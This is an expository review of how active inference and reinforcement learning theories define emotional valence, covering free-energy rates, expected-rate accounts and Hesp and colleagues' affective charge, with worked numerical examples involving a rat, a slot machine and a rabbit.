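# Valence as change in expected free energy or confidence in active inference agents

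## Active inference, reward maximization and valence: the terms explained

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators. It describes an agent (an animal, a person or a computer program) as a system that predicts what it will observe and acts to make its preferred observations likely. In psychology, valence is how good or bad a state is for whoever is in it, on a scale from positive to negative. A few researchers have tried to connect the two. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, proposed that valence is positive while a quantity called free energy is falling and negative while it is rising. Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, tied valence to changes in the agent's confidence in its own plans. The rival view comes from reinforcement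 learning, an older and larger field, and holds that feeling good or bad results from rewards turning out better or worse than predicted.

One small example explains most of the mathematics in these proposals. A rat stands at the junction of a maze. Food lies at the end of the left or right arm, and the rat cannot see which.

### Valence

Psychologists usually define valence as the attractiveness or adverseness of an event, object or situation, and *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* uses the same definition. Below, the word applies to the rat's state, not to the food.

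Valence differs from arousal, which is how activated the animal is. *Affect, desire and interpretation* summarizes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's two-dimensional model, in which excited anticipation and relaxed happiness are both positive but lie at opposite ends of the arousal scale. Anxiety and depression are both negative, but anxiety is high in arousal and depression is low. Valence can also differ from mood, which Joffily and Coricelli describe as a lasting, slowly changing state that isn't clearly about any particular thing. For example, a rat in a bad mood could still feel good briefly while eating.

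An emotion is more specific than its valence. Hope and happiness are both positive, but according to the theories Joffily and Coricelli draw on, a person is happy about something she is certain of and hopes for something she is uncertain of. A theory of valence alone therefore does not fully explain hope. Labelling a number in a program "valence" also does not make it a feeling.

### The generative model and variational free energy

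The rat's generative model is its probabilistic model of how hidden states and its own actions cause what it observes. The hidden state here is the food's position. Say the rat gives "left" a probability of 0.8 and "right" 0.2. These probabilities are its beliefs in a technical sense, which doesn't imply conscious thought. The model also includes a likelihood, the probability of each observation given each hidden state. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) uses a very similar maze, where the agent has a 0.98 chance of finding the reward if it enters the correct arm. The rat here has the same chance, and a 0.02 chance of finding food in the wrong arm.

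The model can be wrong. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) distinguish the model from the generative process, which is the actual process in the world that produces the observations.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model, −ln P(o). If the rat goes left, its model gives food a probability of 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.788, so finding food has a surprise of 0.24 and finding the arm empty has a surprise of 1.55. The term is a little unfortunate, because surprise in this sense is a property of an observation, not a feeling.

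Computing surprise means summing over every hidden state that might have produced the observation. That is trivial with two arms and hopeless in a realistic world, so active inference agents work with an approximate belief Q(s) about the hidden state and compute variational free energy (F) instead:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than surprise. If the rat finds food on the left, F is 0.80 before the rat revises its beliefs. As Q moves towards the correct probability of 0.995 that the food was on the left, F falls to 0.24, which equals the surprise. If the arm is empty, F starts at 3.13 and falls to 1.55.

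F falls after both the good news and the bad, so equating falling free energy with feeling good would imply that the bad news feels good too.

Revising beliefs is one way to lower F. The other is to act, so that the observations come to fit the model.

### Policies, preferences and expected free energy

In active inference, a policy is a sequence of actions that the agent considers, such as "go left, then stay". Van Oostrum and colleagues describe an agent that samples a policy, carries out its first action, discards the rest and samples again at the next step. In reinforcement learning, a policy is instead a rule that maps states to actions. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) notes that an agent following a fixed rule always takes the same action in the same state, while an active inference agent may act differently there as its beliefs change.

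Preferences are a probability distribution over observations. The rat might, for example, assign 0.9 to food and 0.1 to an empty arm. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.11 and −2.30, serve as utilities. Only the difference of 2.2 between them matters because, as Sajid and colleagues note, adding the same constant to every log preference changes nothing. The preferences belong to the agent, not the environment, so *As One and Many* calls the two results of a gambling task "outcome 1" and "outcome 2" rather than "win" and "loss".

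Writing preferences as probabilities means that an observation the agent prefers is also one that it in some sense expects. Joffily and Coricelli accept this and replace desired states with expected ones, adding that a rabbit that expected to visit foxes would not survive long. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference distribution separate from the generative model. The rat example here does the same, so the rat's preference distribution can give food a probability of 0.9 while its generative model predicts food with a probability of 0.788.

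Expected free energy (G) scores a policy by what the agent predicts will follow from it, and lower is better. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, write it as the sum of two terms:

G(π) = D[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

The first term is risk, the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts under policy π and the outcomes it prefers. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is an average over the states the policy may lead to.

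For the rat, going left has a risk of 0.05 and going right has a risk of 1.32. Ambiguity is 0.10 in either arm, because even a rat that knew where the food was would have a 2 per cent chance of being wrong about what it would find. Adding risk and ambiguity gives a G of 0.15 for left and 1.42 for right. If the right arm were so dark that the rat could not tell food from bare floor, its ambiguity would rise to 0.69.

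The same quantity also equals minus the expected information gain, minus the expected log preference. For the left arm, the information gain is 0.42 and the expected log preference is −0.57, which again gives 0.15. This form shows why active inference agents explore. Van Oostrum and colleagues put a cue in their maze that reveals which arm holds the reward. For a rat with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, reading such a cue has an expected information gain of 0.50, even though there is no food there.

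G does not simply follow from F. Parr and Friston tried to derive the agent's prior over policies from F alone, but the result took no account of future observations, which they called unsatisfying. So they assume that agents favour policies with low expected free energy, and they defend this assumption by reductio. If a creature that minimizes free energy did not expect itself to choose such policies, it would infer and pursue others, and so would not be minimizing free energy. The same paper offers an alternative, generalised free energy, which treats future observations as hidden states and yields a policy rule of the same form without the extra assumption. Because F and G are different quantities, a theory of valence that uses F is different from one that uses G.

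### The policy rule and policy precision

An active inference agent turns these scores into probabilities with the following rule:

P(π) = σ(−E(π) − γG(π) − F(π))

σ is the softmax function, which exponentiates every policy's score and divides each result by their total so that they add up to one. The habit term E(π) is low for policies the agent habitually follows (this E is not the averaging sign above). F(π) measures how badly a policy accounts for what the agent has already observed. Van Oostrum and colleagues leave out both terms in their basic version, treating habit as optional and F as relevant only in specific cases.

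A worked example from Smith, Friston and Whyte, in *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, shows that F can change a policy's probability while every G stays the same. The agent has five policies and no habits. The second policy has a G of 9.51 and the others have about 12.5, so the second has a probability of 0.83 when γ is 1. Then an observation arrives that fits the second and third policies (F of 1.7) and fits the other three very badly (F of about 17). This raises the probability of the second policy to 0.95.

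The remaining symbol, γ, is policy precision, the weight the agent gives to expected free energy when it chooses. Some authors use its inverse, β. If the rat at the junction has no habits and has not yet observed anything that favours either arm, it goes left with a probability of 0.99 when γ is 4. When γ is 0.25, the probability is 0.58, which is close to chance. The two cases differ only in how much the rat trusts its values of G, since those values, its preferences and its beliefs about the food are the same in both.

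γ is therefore usually interpreted as confidence. *Synthetic Spatial Foraging With Active Inference in a Geocaching Task* describes it as confidence that the chosen policy will bring preferred outcomes or resolve uncertainty. Mathematically, γ works like the inverse temperature that controls how random choices are in many other decision models. But according to *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, the agent re-estimates γ from moment to moment, whereas inverse temperature is fixed. Hesp and colleagues derive valence from these re-estimates and call it affective charge.

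Precision is different from certainty about which action is best. Suppose the rat thinks the food is equally likely to be in either arm. The two values of G are then identical, and the probability of going left is 0.5 whether γ is 4 or 0.25. A rat can therefore have high precision and no idea which way to go. A rat that hardly trusts its forecasts can also be nearly certain to go left. With a γ of only 0.25, a habit that favours left by 3 units sends the rat left with a probability of 0.96. An observer who sees only a single choice cannot tell whether it came from a high γ, a strong habit or a large gap in G, which makes it hard to infer valence from behaviour.

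### The reward-maximizing agent

In reinforcement learning, a reward-maximizing agent learns which action to take in each situation to maximize its expected total reward, where reward is a numerical signal. Sajid and colleagues take this account from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. It rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of such a signal. Some reward-maximizing agents learn a model of their environment and plan with it, while others learn directly from experience.

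Most of them rely on a value function, V(s), which gives the total future reward the agent expects from state s onwards. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it computes a reward prediction error:

δ = r + d·V(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Textbooks usually write it as γ, but γ already means something else here. In words, δ is the reward received plus the change in predicted future reward. The agent then shifts V(s) by a fraction of δ, so its predictions improve with experience.

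In this example, food is worth 1, an empty arm is worth 0, and there is no discounting. A rat about to go left has a V of 0.788, so δ is +0.21 if it finds food and −0.79 if it finds nothing. If a light that reliably signals food on the left comes on before the rat moves, V rises to 0.98 and δ is +0.19, though the rat has eaten nothing. Eating the food then produces a δ of only +0.02. A theory that equates valence with δ therefore places nearly all of the pleasure at the moment when the light comes on.

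Both frameworks have also been used to explain dopamine. Neuroscientists have long interpreted bursts of dopamine as reward prediction errors, while active inference researchers interpret dopamine as a signal of policy precision.

### What is in dispute

The most basic disagreement is over which quantity valence is. The candidates include the rate at which F falls, a change in γ, and δ. The light in the maze could plausibly move all of them in the pleasant direction at once, so easy cases like this do little to distinguish the theories. Other theories start with the body. *Metacognitive Feelings* discusses accounts on which emotion arises from regulating bodily processes such as heartbeat and breathing, and finds them compatible with accounts on which emotion reflects how fast prediction errors shrink.

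It is also unclear whether reward could replace active inference. Sajid and colleagues concede that one could read a reward function as a log preference, or the other way round. They still see a difference in aim: a reward maximizer tries to spend all of its time in the most rewarding state, while an active inference agent tries to make its outcomes match a distribution. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) identifies ambiguity as the term that G gains when the agent cannot observe the state directly. But a designer could reward a reinforcement learning agent for information as well as for food, and it is not obvious how much of the difference between the two approaches would then remain.

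Even if both matters were settled, it would remain open whether having the right quantity makes an agent a candidate for emotion. Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, argue that prediction errors alone cannot account for the subjective, evaluative side of emotional experience, and they look for valence in value judgments that involve a concept of the self. Other theorists set architectural criteria, which concern how a system is organized rather than what it says or does. On any view of that kind, a program that computes δ or γ correctly might still have no emotions.

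## Valence as the rate at which free energy falls

Joffily and Coricelli started from the free-energy principle, according to which any creature that keeps itself alive must minimize free energy, and the much older idea that people approach pleasure and avoid pain. If both are true, the simplest link between them is that pleasure goes with falling free energy. So they defined the valence of a state at time t as −F′(t), where F is variational free energy and F′ is its rate of change. While F stays constant, valence is neutral, however high or low F is.

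In their simulation, Joffily and Coricelli compute F once per observation, after the agent has updated its beliefs, and compare it with the value for the previous observation. The rat that finds the left arm empty can therefore have negative valence even though its F falls as it takes in the bad news. Suppose it sets out with the same beliefs on two trips, finding food on the first (F of 0.24) and nothing on the second (F of 1.55). F rises between the trips, so the rat's valence on the second is negative, as it should be.

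One reason to tie valence to the change in F rather than its level is that people get used to almost any steady condition. Hardly anyone enjoys the steady low surprise of staring at a wall, for example. Joffily and Coricelli cite the emotion theorist Ben-Zeev, who argued that losing a satisfaction leaves people miserable rather than neutral, and that losing a misery leaves them happy. They also point to jokes and magic tricks, which please people most when they get the joke or see how the trick works, as surprise drops from high to low.

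### Six emotions from two derivatives

In older theories that distinguish hope from happiness by certainty, relief and disappointment occur when uncertainty ends. For example, a passenger who feared that her train was late is relieved when she becomes certain that it isn't. Joffily and Coricelli replaced certainty in these definitions with the second derivative F″, which relates to F as acceleration relates to position.

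| Emotion | F′ | F″ | Behaviour of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | negative | negative | falls faster and faster |
| Happiness | negative | positive | falls more and more slowly |
| Fear | positive | positive | rises faster and faster |
| Unhappiness | positive | negative | rises more and more slowly |
| Relief | just below zero | negative | has just turned from rising to falling |
| Disappointment | just above zero | positive | has just turned from falling to rising |
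| Neutral surprise | zero | zero | stays constant |

An invented series of F values runs through all seven. In discrete steps, F′ is the current F minus the previous F, and F″ is the current F′ minus the previous F′.

| Step | F | F′ | F″ | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | neutral surprise |
| 2 | 4.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | fear |
| 3 | 5.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 | fear |
| 4 | 5.9 | +0.5 | −0.5 | unhappiness |
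| 5 | 5.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | relief |
| 6 | 5.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | hope |
| 7 | 4.8 | −0.3 | +0.4 | happiness |
| 8 | 4.9 | +0.1 | +0.4 | disappointment |
| 9 | 5.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 | fear |

The agent is afraid at step 2, where F is 4.4, and hopeful at step 6, where F is 5.1. It feels worse at step 2 even though F is lower, and therefore better, there. If F had stayed at 5.9 from step 4 onwards, the agent would have become neutral, which makes steady pain difficult to explain with this theory.

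The definitions also restrict the order in which emotions can occur. F′ has to pass through zero to change sign, so an agent can get from fear or unhappiness to a positive emotion only through relief, and from a positive emotion to a negative one only through disappointment. Fear and unhappiness can alternate freely, as can hope and happiness.

Joffily and Coricelli stipulate the labels. They assume that an agent whose F falls faster and faster hopes to reach a state of lower F soon. But an agent could meet the condition for hope without representing the future, since both derivatives describe only how F has changed so far.

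### What negative valence does to learning

A definition of valence is more convincing if it gives valence a function. In this theory, the agent uses valence to judge when to distrust what it has learned. Rising free energy is evidence that the world has changed. If it has, recent observations are a better guide than old ones, so the agent should learn faster. In a stable world it should learn slowly, so that a few odd observations don't change its beliefs too much.

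Joffily and Coricelli put this into one equation. Let u be the agent's estimation uncertainty, which is the variance of its belief about some hidden state, as ordinary free-energy minimization sets it. Emotion then adjusts u to u*:

ln u* = ln u + λF′ − τ

The parameter λ ≥ 0 is the agent's sensitivity to its own valence. Mood, τ, multiplies uncertainty by the same factor at every step, whatever the agent observes. A negative τ represents a bad mood and raises uncertainty. With λ = 0.8 and τ = −0.13, a rise of 1 in F multiplies the agent's uncertainty by about 2.5, while a fall of 1 roughly halves it.

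An agent in a bad mood therefore gives too much weight to recent events, and one in a good mood relies too much on older ones. Joffily and Coricelli connect these extremes with depression and mania. They predict that people's ability to track a given rate of change follows an inverted U as mood rises, so an experimenter should be able to improve it by raising a mood that is too low for that rate or lowering one that is too high. They report no data on this prediction.

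They concede that the rule may look ad hoc. In its defence, they mention optimization methods such as Levenberg–Marquardt regularization, which also adjust their steps when the quantity being minimized fails to change as expected. The analogy is loose, though, because those methods then take smaller steps, while an agent with negative valence takes larger ones.

### The slot machine

Joffily and Coricelli tried the rule on a simulated agent that watches a slot machine. The machine pays out $1 or $0, and the agent estimates the probability p of $1. The agent saw 320 outcomes in three stages, a scenario they took from Mathys and colleagues. For the first 100 outcomes, the true probability was 0.5. For the next 120, it alternated between 0.9 and 0.1, switching every 20 outcomes. The last stage repeated the first 100 outcomes in the same order.

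Internally the agent tracks a tendency x, which can be any number and which a sigmoid function converts into p. After each outcome o (1 or 0) it updates its uncertainty and then its estimate:

1/u(new) = 1/u* + p(1 − p)

x(new) = x + u(new) × (o − p)

Uncertainty matters so much here because, as the second line shows, it is the learning rate, the number by which the agent multiplies each prediction error.

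The comparison agent used a model by Mathys and colleagues that does not include valence. It explicitly estimates volatility, the speed at which the machine's tendency drifts, as an additional hidden state. The model has three hidden states and three parameters, compared with two of each for the agent with valence.

With λ and τ both at zero, the agent learned as if the machine never changed. By the update rule above, its uncertainty could only shrink, from 1 at the start to around 0.04 after 100 outcomes. By the volatile stage, new outcomes barely changed its estimate, which settled at 0.5 and followed none of the swings.

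Then they set mood to −0.13 and left sensitivity (λ) at zero. This alone made the agent follow the swings much as the agent that estimates volatility does. A mood of −0.13 multiplies uncertainty by 1.14 before each outcome, so when p is near 0.5 the learning rate levels off at about 0.49 instead of sinking towards zero, and the agent keeps discounting old evidence at a fixed rate. Valence has no effect on this because λ is zero. The largest improvement in the simulation, from missing the swings entirely to following them, therefore comes from a constant that could just as well be called a forgetting rate.

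When sensitivity was raised to 0.8, the estimate moved faster and came closer to the true probability, and uncertainty now differed clearly between the calm stages and the volatile one. Uncertainty rose mainly after negative valence and fell after positive valence. It also returned to a fairly stable baseline in the last stage, whereas the volatility-estimating agent was less stable there than in the first stage, even though both stages had the same outcomes. Joffily and Coricelli plot a single run per setting and give no score for accuracy, so it is hard to judge how much valence helped.

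They also checked whether their definitions of emotion agree with the older ones. Over 100 new runs, with sensitivity at 0.4 and mood still at −0.13, they averaged the agent's uncertainty just after each emotion began. In the calm stages, it averaged 0.68 after hope or fear and 0.58 after happiness or unhappiness. In the volatile stage, the averages were 1.07 and 0.69. Hope and fear therefore go with more uncertainty, as psychologists have long held, even though no definition in the table mentions uncertainty. This is a nice result, but it has two weaknesses. The averages pool hope with fear, so they do not show that hope alone fits the pattern. They also measure uncertainty after the valence rule has adjusted it, so part of any difference may come from the rule.

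A bigger problem with calling the signal valence is that the agent doesn't act and has no preference for winning. Its free energy treats the two outcomes alike, so swapping $1 and $0 throughout the game would leave its valence the same at every step. Suppose a losing streak has brought p down to 0.1. A win then has a surprise of 2.30 and a loss has a surprise of 0.11. The first win after the streak makes valence negative and the loss that follows makes it positive, which is the opposite of what a gambler would feel.

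The simulation therefore supports the claim that the rate of change of F is a useful signal that the world is changing. It offers little support for the claim that this rate is how good or bad things are for the agent, because the only thing that can be good or bad for the agent in this model is whether it is right.

### Pleasant surprises

The gambler is one case of a general objection, which is that some surprises are delightful and some fully expected events are awful. Joffily and Coricelli answer that a generative model has many levels, from raw sensation up to abstract beliefs about one's life, and that each level has its own free energy and its own valence. When an old friend from far away turns up at the door, the visit violates expectations about where people are, so valence at that level is negative. It also fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones, so valence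 at that level is positive. In the reverse case, a pedestrian watches a cyclist heading straight for her. The bicycle moves just as she predicts, but being hit violates her expectation of walking down the street unharmed.

In *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, Van de Cruys (2017) makes the same argument about a harder case from the neuroscientists Gershman and Daw. Someone who has been poor all her life has every reason to expect poverty, so should she refuse a winning lottery ticket? He replies that she still expects to be well fed and to provide for her family, and that the ticket serves those expectations. He adds that in some studies of humans and monkeys, the first reaction to a surprise was negative even when the surprise was good. If that finding is general, it fits the idea of conflicting valences rather well.

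The reply that appeals to levels is coherent, but it makes the theory very flexible, because for almost any feeling one can find some level at which an expectation was met or broken. Joffily and Coricelli anticipate this complaint and answer that a test has to fix the generative model first and derive the feelings from it. That is the right standard, but it exposes a problem with their own slot-machine agent. When the model is fixed and has no level at which the agent expects to win, the formula gives the wrong feelings for a gambler. They admit that they don't know which levels matter most, but guess that the feeling of surprise depends on the lower levels and felt valence on the higher ones.

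### Progress, and progress relative to expectation

Van de Cruys works with prediction errors instead of free energy. He starts from predictive processing, in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, and only the mismatches travel upwards. Under simplifying assumptions, minimizing free energy amounts to minimizing these errors, so his first definition is close to that of Joffily and Coricelli. Valence is positive while prediction error shrinks and negative while it grows. For example, a meal greatly reduces the error for a hungry animal, whose body is far from its expected state, but reduces it little for an animal that has just eaten.

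One attraction of this view is that it needs no separate evaluator, because Van de Cruys equates valence with how prediction errors change. Many other theories of emotion have the brain first represent a situation and then score it, which can leave the scoring unexplained. On Van de Cruys's view, a person can take pleasure in almost anything she can get better at predicting, including abstract art and stories.

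He cites a directly relevant experiment that used the Stroop task, in which people see colour words in ink that may or may not match, and find the mismatches unpleasant. Schouppe and colleagues found that people showed more positive affect after solving a mismatched item than after a matched one. If feelings depended only on current error, there would be no reason to expect this difference. A fall in error explains it, but so does a reward prediction error, since people may be less confident of getting a hard item right and so do better than they predicted.

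Van de Cruys also cites a study by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, in which monkeys chose to see cues about a coming reward even though their choice could not change the reward. Midbrain dopamine neurons responded to this information much as they do to ordinary rewards. This is good evidence that animals value information, but weaker evidence about valence, because expected free energy also predicts that animals will want information, without any assumption about feelings.

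The definition has two problems that Van de Cruys tries to fix. The first is that an agent could cheat by turning from a leaf blowing in the wind, which is nearly impossible to predict, to a blank white wall, which would make its prediction error plunge. The roboticists Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner raised this problem for artificial agents. Van de Cruys answers that the brain compares errors only within one domain, so turning to the wall doesn't count as progress in predicting the leaf.

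The other problem is that people constantly reduce prediction errors, even while walking down a street, and feel almost nothing. To address this, Van de Cruys borrows from the psychologists Carver and Scheier, who argued in 1990 that emotion depends on how a person's progress towards a goal compares with the progress they expected. On this view, intense emotion comes from errors that shrink faster or slower than expected. The rate of reduction itself may still affect background mood, such as the diffuse well-being of someone absorbed in a task.

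This amendment explains why a person who makes excellent progress can be miserable if she expects even more of herself. It also gives an account of laughter. A joke builds up prediction error so steeply that the listener expects to resolve it slowly, if at all. The punchline then lets her reinterpret everything at once, and the error falls much faster than she expected.

However, the amendment changes the theory. Joffily and Coricelli's formula, −F′, contains no expected rate, so an agent that reduces its free energy more slowly than usual still has positive valence under their theory, but may well feel bad under the amended version.

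### Play, curiosity and boredom

If living things minimize surprise, why don't they find a dark room and stay there? The standard answer is that a body expects food and warmth, so a dark room soon becomes very surprising. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, accept this answer but think it leaves out play, since a creature could leave the room to eat and drink and still have no desire for adventure. Minimizing expected free energy partly explains why a creature would explore, because it favours policies that bring information. But it doesn't yet explain why people enjoy exploring.

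They answer that reducing error faster than expected feels good, and that new things offer the best chance of doing so. An agent's progress can be plotted as the total error it has dealt with over time, and it feels good when the slope is steeper than it expected. This happens to someone who finds herself chatting easily with a stranger in her second language. Someone on crutches with a broken leg is frustrated because everything takes him longer, so his slope is shallower than he is used to. A sudden large error needn't feel bad if the agent can see how to resolve it.

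Boredom fits this account. A concertgoer may be bored because the symphony is so familiar that it leaves her nothing to work out, or because it is so complex that she can't make sense of it. Her error is low in the first case and high in the second, but in both she has no prospect of reducing it faster than she expects to. A theory that equated bad feeling with high error couldn't explain why the familiar symphony bores her.

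Some evidence suggests that animals and infants behave as if they were looking for situations where free energy falls quickly. Both Van de Cruys and Kiverstein and colleagues cite a 1957 experiment by Dember and colleagues, in which rats moved on to parts of a maze whose walls were slightly more complex than those they had preferred before. Kidd and colleagues found that infants look longest at things that are neither very simple nor very complex. Robots built to seek out whatever they are currently learning fastest progress from simple skills to harder ones without anyone setting the order. Oudeyer and colleagues call the places where these robots learn fastest "progress niches", and note that each one disappears as the robot masters it.

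These studies support the claim that the rate of learning guides exploration, but none of them measured how the rats, infants or robots felt. Kiverstein and colleagues make the further claim that animals detect this rate through pleasure, and they argue for it using examples from everyday life.

They also use valence in choosing policies. When free energy rises quickly, the agent is doing badly and should lower its confidence in its current policies. When errors keep shrinking, it has grounds to raise that confidence. They describe this in words, without an update equation. The proposal is close to affective charge, which is itself a change in confidence in policies. It differs slightly from Joffily and Coricelli's account, in which negative valence makes the agent doubt its beliefs about the world rather than its policies.

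Kiverstein and colleagues differ from both earlier accounts by locating valence in the relation between the agent and what its surroundings offer it, which makes valence more than a property of emotional experience. An apple attracts a hungry person until she bites into it and finds it rotten, and then it repels her. They think a situation as a whole can also attract or repel, and they tie this overall valence to the rate of error reduction.

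### Bodily signals and the predicted rate

In one family of body-based theories, an emotion arises when the brain predicts signals from inside the body and infers their causes. *Affective experience in the predictive mind* (Fernandez Velasco and Loev, 2020) compares this family with theories based on error dynamics, and its case against the body-based family is one of the best arguments for tying valence to progress.

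They first argue that predicting and sensing the body is not enough for valence, because some bodily experiences have none. A person can feel her heart beating without feeling good or bad about it. People with pain asymbolia are aware of pain but indifferent to it. Patients with Cotard syndrome, some of whom believe that they are dead, lose feeling in general, but their awareness of the body remains intact.

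The neuroscientists Seth and Tsakiris give a more careful version, which counts only the predictions the brain uses to control the body, for example to keep blood pressure within safe limits. Fernandez Velasco and Loev reply with an example from the philosopher Jennifer Corns, the pleasure of listening to a Chopin cello sonata. It is hard to think of any vital bodily variable the sonata helps keep in range.

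They also ask what would make such a prediction positive or negative. Control-oriented predictions work by making themselves come true, so a brain that predicted dangerous blood pressure in this sense would steer the body towards it. This makes it hard to explain a bad feeling as a prediction that vital variables will leave their safe range. Intensity is also hard to explain by consequences for the body, since people can enjoy a sunset intensely when those consequences are negligible. The rate of error reduction avoids both problems because a rate has a sign and a size.

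Fernandez Velasco and Loev point out that some prediction error is always present, so if all error felt bad, people could feel less bad but never good. This is a problem for an early version of Van de Cruys's theory, which treated every prediction error as negative, although that view is simpler than tying valence to the rate at which error changes. The theory could count error below some threshold as pleasant, but the threshold would then need explaining.

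Fernandez Velasco and Loev think the rate theories fail to explain why feelings are conscious. They draw on the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's suggestion that people consciously perceive whatever their brain currently predicts with the highest probability. The brain may have no prediction about the actual rate at which its prediction errors are falling. So they identify valence with the expected rate of error reduction, which is a prediction and can become conscious in the way other predictions do. This argument depends on Hohwy's suggestion, so someone who explains consciousness differently has less reason to prefer the expected rate to the actual one.

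The change also helps them explain what a feeling is about. The object of a feeling is whatever the brain takes to be the most likely cause of the expected change in its rate of error reduction. A hiker who sees a bear expects things to start going badly and attributes this to the bear, so her fear is about the bear. They still give the body a role, presenting their theory as a synthesis in which feelings guide an organism towards a healthy bodily state by guiding it towards less error over time.

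The phrase "expected rate" can mislead because raising the expected rate has opposite effects on valence in these theories. Van de Cruys, like Kiverstein and colleagues, compares actual progress with the expected rate, so a higher expected rate makes the same progress feel worse. Fernandez Velasco and Loev equate valence with the expected rate itself, so a higher rate makes the person feel better. Suppose a language student made 20 mistakes a page last week, expected to make 15 this week and makes 17. If mistakes stand in for free energy, her valence is +3 by Joffily and Coricelli's formula and −2 when measured against her expectation. On Fernandez Velasco and Loev's theory, how she feels depends on how fast she now thinks her mistakes will fall, which neither number determines.

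## Valence as a change in confidence about one's own policies

Joffily and Coricelli's slot-machine agent has no preference for winning, because its free energy depends only on how well it predicts. Hesp and colleagues tie valence more narrowly to the agent's confidence in its action model, the part of the generative model that predicts the results of the agent's own policies. This makes valence depend on preferences, because expected free energy, G, depends on them.

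Policy precision, γ, measures this confidence. Hesp and colleagues call the agent's estimate of γ "subjective fitness", meaning the agent's own sense of how well its model is working for it. The estimate can be badly wrong, as when a gambler completely trusts a betting system that is ruining him. It is useful because an agent can compute it in any environment, whether looking for food or for the right word.

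Kiverstein and colleagues described changes in this confidence only in words. Hesp and colleagues gave an equation for the change, which they called affective charge (AC). Any quantity proposed as valence must be able to take both positive and negative values. Affective charge can, unlike most measures of the mismatch between predictions and outcomes.

### Deriving affective charge

The agent doesn't know in advance how far to trust its values of G, so it treats γ as an unknown with a prior. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) gives the usual choice, a gamma distribution (the name is unrelated to the symbol γ) with shape 1 and rate β. The density of γ is then βe^(−βγ) and its mean is 1/β, so an agent with a high β expects to have little confidence.

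The agent also treats its own policy as something to infer, so it has two sets of beliefs about policies at each step:

π₀ = σ(−E − γG)

π = σ(−E − γG − F)

The second line is the usual policy rule and gives the posterior beliefs, π. The prior beliefs, π₀, leave out F, the term for what the agent has already observed. *Unveiling the Aha! moment* makes the same distinction between beliefs before and after the evidence, but omits habits and fixes γ at 1.

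Affective charge compares the average G under the two sets of beliefs:

AC = π₀·G − π·G = (π₀ − π)·G

The dot means the agent multiplies each policy's G by that policy's probability and adds the results. AC is positive if the evidence has moved the agent's beliefs towards policies with a lower G, and negative if towards policies with a higher G.

So far this is only a fall in average G. Its connection with confidence comes from asking which γ would best have predicted the policy beliefs that the agent ended up with. With flat habits, the average log probability of a policy, given γ, is

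−γ(π·G) − ln Σ exp(−γG)

The slope of this expression with respect to γ is π₀·G − π·G, which is exactly AC. The log of the prior on γ adds a slope of −β. The total, −(β − AC), is the slope of the log density of another gamma distribution, with shape 1 and rate β − AC. The agent therefore revises β and γ as follows:

β(new) = β − AC

γ(new) = 1 / (β − AC)

Informally, an agent that finds itself following better policies than it expected has been giving G too little weight, since a larger γ would have led it to expect those policies. If it finds itself following worse policies than it expected, it has been giving G too much weight.

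AC therefore measures both a fall in policy-averaged G and a change in precision. It exactly equals the fall in β, while γ changes in the same direction as AC but by a different amount. A table in Hesp and colleagues' paper gives AC with the sign used here, but the sign is reversed elsewhere in the paper. Sajid and colleagues' update rule, which sets the new β to β + (π − π₀)·G, agrees with the table.

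### A worked example

Suppose a rabbit has two policies, to keep feeding or to bolt for its burrow. Feeding has a G of 1. Bolting has a G of 3, because it means losing a meal and may not work. The rabbit has no habits, and β is 1, so γ is also 1. Its prior beliefs are 0.88 for feeding and 0.12 for bolting, which gives an average G of 1.238.

In the rabbit's model, quiet surroundings fit feeding a little better than bolting, while signs of danger fit bolting much better. The table shows a single update after each of three possible observations.

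| Observation | F (feed, bolt) | Posterior beliefs | Average G | AC | New β | New γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0, 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.095 | +0.14 | 0.856 | 1.17 |
| A rustle | 3, 0 | 0.27, 0.73 | 2.462 | −1.22 | 2.224 | 0.45 |
| A fox in plain view | 8, 0 | 0.002, 0.998 | 2.995 | −1.76 | 2.757 | 0.36 |

A full simulation repeats the update because the new γ changes the prior beliefs, and therefore AC. Repeating it until the values stop changing gives a γ of 1.13 after the quiet, 0.45 after the rustle and 0.42 after the fox. The signs and the order stay the same.

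The example also shows why AC can represent both good and bad valence when simpler measures can't. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rabbit's posterior and prior policy beliefs is 0.03 after the quiet and 1.01 after the rustle. A divergence is never negative, so it measures how much the rabbit's beliefs changed but not whether the change was good or bad. AC weights the same change by G, so it can be positive or negative.

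Good news can change AC much less than bad news in this example. The rabbit already gave feeding a probability of 0.88, so even conclusive evidence for feeding could only lower the average G from 1.238 to 1, an AC of +0.24. Conclusive evidence for bolting would raise it to 3, an AC of −1.76, and the fox produces an AC very close to that limit. A rabbit that started with a γ of 2 could have an AC of at most +0.04. An agent that is confident and already on its best policy therefore has little room to feel better and much more room to feel worse. This seems roughly true of people, who hardly notice when a routine journey goes to plan but mind a good deal when it doesn't.

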